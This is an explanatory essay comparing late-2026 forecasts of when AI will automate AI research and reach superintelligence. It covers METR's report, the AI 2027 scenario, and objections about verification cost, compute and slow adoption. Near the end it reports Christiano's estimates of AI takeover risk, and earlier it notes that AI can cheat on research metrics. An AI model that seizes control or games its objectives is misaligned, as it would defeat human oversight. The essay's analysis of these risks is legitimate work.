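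Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Three days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

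In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of the institute's expert panel from April and May. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, expected "weakly general" AI before the first general AI system. In September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper on automated research, which the Brazilian magazine Exame covered. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

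| Forecaster and date | Arrival of AI near the human level | What follows, and how fast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | AI better than top experts at nearly everything, 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI equal to the best AI researchers, within months to a couple of years | AI equal to the best experts in every field, by 2030 | – |
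| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | – | Superintelligence within a year, about 1 in 3 | Development does not slow |
| Erdil, 27 November 2026 | Full automation, median 2040 | Intelligence explosion before 2029, about 20% | – |
| Hinton, Bengio and others, September 2026 | Automation of research projects that take months, possibly by mid-2028 | – | Tentative extrapolations hold |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, August 2028; general AI, October 2032 | – | – |
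| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, median 2050 | – | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task, 50% by 2047 | – | Science continues without disruption |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to excel in only one. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart partly because the general system also has to control a robot that can assemble a model car. Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

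The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median chance of 80 percent that AGI will arrive before 2100, and its median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Together, these figures imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent some time after that.

Few of these forecasts cover how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years. Lifland and colleagues think the comparable step could take months.

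### Which forecasts moved after METR's report

Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single source of evidence is METR's finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 percent chance that one would arrive before 2029.

In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano attributes his change of view to METR's report and the recent run of AI results in mathematics and computer science. He adds that he had underestimated the speed of AI progress for years. Patel also cites METR, but his views had been shifting since the summer.

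The other groups' figures in the table all predate METR's report, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 is partly due to what people knew when they answered. An updated survey might narrow it, but Erdil kept a median of 2040 when interviewed three weeks after the report was published.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear catastrophe from AI, most expect the extreme risks to be years away, not months.

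Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each capability point | July or December 2027 |
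| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, the forecasts based on it would all be too early.

The last method also relies on the model's extremes, because it keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance to AI speeding up progress as much as that estimate implies. The mismatch may equally mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model and reached no strong conclusion.

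### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, through these stages:

1. In early 2026, AI assistants make OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50 percent faster.
2. In March 2027 it has a superhuman coder. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Progress on algorithms is only about four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still need computing power and somebody still has to decide which ones to run.
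3. By September 2027 it has a superhuman AI researcher, which is also better than people at making those decisions. OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.
4. Around the end of 2027 the AI researchers produce superintelligence.

Most of the scenario depends on the jump from four times to about fifty times. That jump requires AI to develop what researchers call taste, the judgement to pick experiments that will prove useful. Better taste yields more useful results from the same chips, whereas faster coding mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run.

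A scenario as specific as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong in places. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals the AI adopts. The scenario's dates were also earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent of its predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

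The results behind the average differ widely. They estimated that AI's speed-up of research in early 2026, which drives everything else in the scenario, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction were much closer to the predictions. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

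The project's dates have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025, a new model put fully automated coding about three years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the method because nobody could say what time horizon would amount to fully automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers. Swings of this size within a year suggest that readers should allow a wide margin of error around any single date from the project.

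### Would automated research take off?

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software intelligence explosion. He thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within the next three years, such an explosion will compress roughly ten years of progress into six months.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. His forecast therefore depends on both when research is automated and how fast progress is afterward. As an invented example, suppose one person gives a 75 percent chance to automated research before 2029, and a 70 percent chance to an intelligence explosion if that happens. The chance of both is about 53 percent. For someone who gives 40 and 50 percent instead, it is 20 percent. Two moderate disagreements can therefore produce forecasts as far apart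 as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's.

Growth models can't yet determine the second number because their central estimates are close to the line between acceleration and slowdown. Erdil and Kokotajlo do agree that even a 20 percent chance warrants a serious plan.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel begins his case for a sudden change with recent progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By his account, an OpenAI system then took 88 hours in 2026 to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

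He thinks AI improved so quickly at mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model practise thousands of times and learn from each result. A computer can also check results in AI research, such as whether a new training method produces a better model. So he expects AI to go from a helpful assistant to the best AI researcher in the world just as abruptly.

In an essay that Patel quotes, Toby Ord wrote that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies in November's results. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject and value a proof partly for the ideas it leads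 to, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because they already knew about its central component. A tireless system that combined known ideas might have found it sooner. But although the right combination is easy to recognise now, in 2015 it was one of a great many, and somebody would have had to test the others too.

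#### What it costs to check a result

A program can check a formal proof line by line, and a proof that passes has no known gaps. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* recounts that people soon confirmed that a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ran without errors, while leading mathematicians were only starting to understand it.

Testing ideas in AI research is expensive. If one idea in 500 works and each test uses $2,000 of computing, each success costs an average of $1 million, however fast AI produces the ideas.

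Training results also vary by chance. If 5 percent of useless ideas look good in a first test, those 500 ideas will produce about 25 false successes along with the real one. Researchers can repeat the tests at a larger scale to tell which is real, but this uses more computing power.

Patel's own research illustrates the expense. His *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a study of whether better data or better model designs explain more of the progress in early training since 2019. The study found that data explained more, and its computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000.

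Another disagreement is about what to measure. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that turning a vague aim into a score that AI can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that researchers already have good scores, such as how well a model in the first stage of training predicts text it has never seen. He also suggests testing how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

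Prediction error is easy to measure once the model exists, but it is only a rough guide to how well the model would do research. The physics test comes closer to what people care about, but every attempt requires a new model. Patel's better argument is that improvements in learning methods tend to carry over to other kinds of data. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images and general text.

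Christiano accepts the comparison with reservations. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but points out that companies are investing far more in automating it. The comparison seems strongest for work such as making code run faster, where a test takes minutes, and much weaker for choosing a research direction whose benefits will appear only in a model a hundred times larger.

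#### How far the skill carries over

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies. The time horizon is therefore roughly 40 to 60 times longer on the easily verified tasks than on the typical internal ones.

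Naam finds an even larger gap for *AI 2027*, which he says overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so if the horizon for real tasks doubled every four months, the gap alone would delay the forecast by only a little over two years. A more serious problem for the forecast is Naam's evidence that, at OpenAI, the horizon for real tasks has grown much more slowly than the horizon for tests. If that continues, the gap will keep widening.

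Patel agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and complains that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. He expects automated researchers to fix these weaknesses by finding better ways for AI to learn. Naam wants to see the progress in real work before accepting this forecast.

### Are language models the wrong kind of system?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, a view he repeated in September 2026. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate as a language model writes its answer in small pieces. If each piece has a 0.1 percent chance of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 pieces stays correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never does.

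LeCun's arithmetic is right, but his assumption fits current models poorly. They often notice and repair their own mistakes, and they complete programming tasks that take people many hours, which they would almost always fail if his assumption held.

LeCun's argument about learning is harder to dismiss. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. The child learns how objects move and what people want, which text describes only in part. He concludes that AI needs a different design that learns a model of the world from sources such as video.

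Like LeCun, Kokotajlo considers inefficient learning a limitation of current AI. But he expects it to disappear soon after machines take over AI research, because they would find better methods. The two could therefore agree about today's models and still disagree about the next five years. LeCun's objection rules out an intelligence explosion only if language models can't help invent their own replacement.

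### Will computing power run short?

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 for a different reason. Developers have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning, but he estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it takes an enormous amount of compute. Raising the compute for this training 10,000-fold improved test scores about as much as giving a finished model 100 times as much compute to answer questions.

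Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their budgets. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises total compute by 9 percent. Once it uses as much as the rest, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Further gains like those of 2024 and 2025 may therefore be much more expensive.

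Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down, leaving aside any help from automated research. Christiano thinks growth must end eventually but sees no evidence that it will within four years. Ord's argument is a good reason to doubt that recent trends will simply continue. It is weaker if AI researchers find methods that use computing power better, so the disagreement again depends on how strong the feedback is.

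### Capable machines and slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own delays. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange buildings and working practices designed around steam engines. Hospitals and courts, where mistakes do serious harm, will have good reasons to move slowly with AI.

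This is a strong argument against assuming that a capable model will change most jobs within a year. But Noahpinion notes from the same history that a technology can spread quickly within a particular use once it becomes worth adopting there.

This argument is weaker against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools within days without waiting for customers such as hospitals to approve them. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy while Patel is right about AI research. In that case, superintelligence might exist for some time before most people noticed much change at work.

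### If somebody slows development

Lifland and colleagues and Christiano all make their forecasts on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Allowing for a slowdown lowers the probabilities. For example, suppose Christiano's one in three chance of superintelligence within the year would fall to one in twenty if companies slowed down, and there is an even chance that they do. The overall chance is then about 19 percent.

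Christiano is trying to prevent that condition from being met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks better security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

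His reasons depend on his estimate of the danger. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that building AI as fast as possible would carry a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover. He adds that no quantitative model supports any such number, so people should treat it as an informed opinion.

A slowdown might delay the forecast dates less than its supporters hope. Noahpinion calculates that halving the pace of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030. Those two years could still be valuable to anyone trying to improve security, but much less so to someone who thinks the problem has no solution.

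Companies would also need a way to tell whether they were slowing down. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and proposed it as a measure for pacing development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower value means better prediction. Publishing it regularly would help outsiders see a change of pace, but the figures would not reflect improvements that developers make after the first stage of training.

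A deliberate slowdown would also make the forecasts harder to grade. If companies held back and 2027 ended without a superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues' forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because it applies only if there is no such slowdown.
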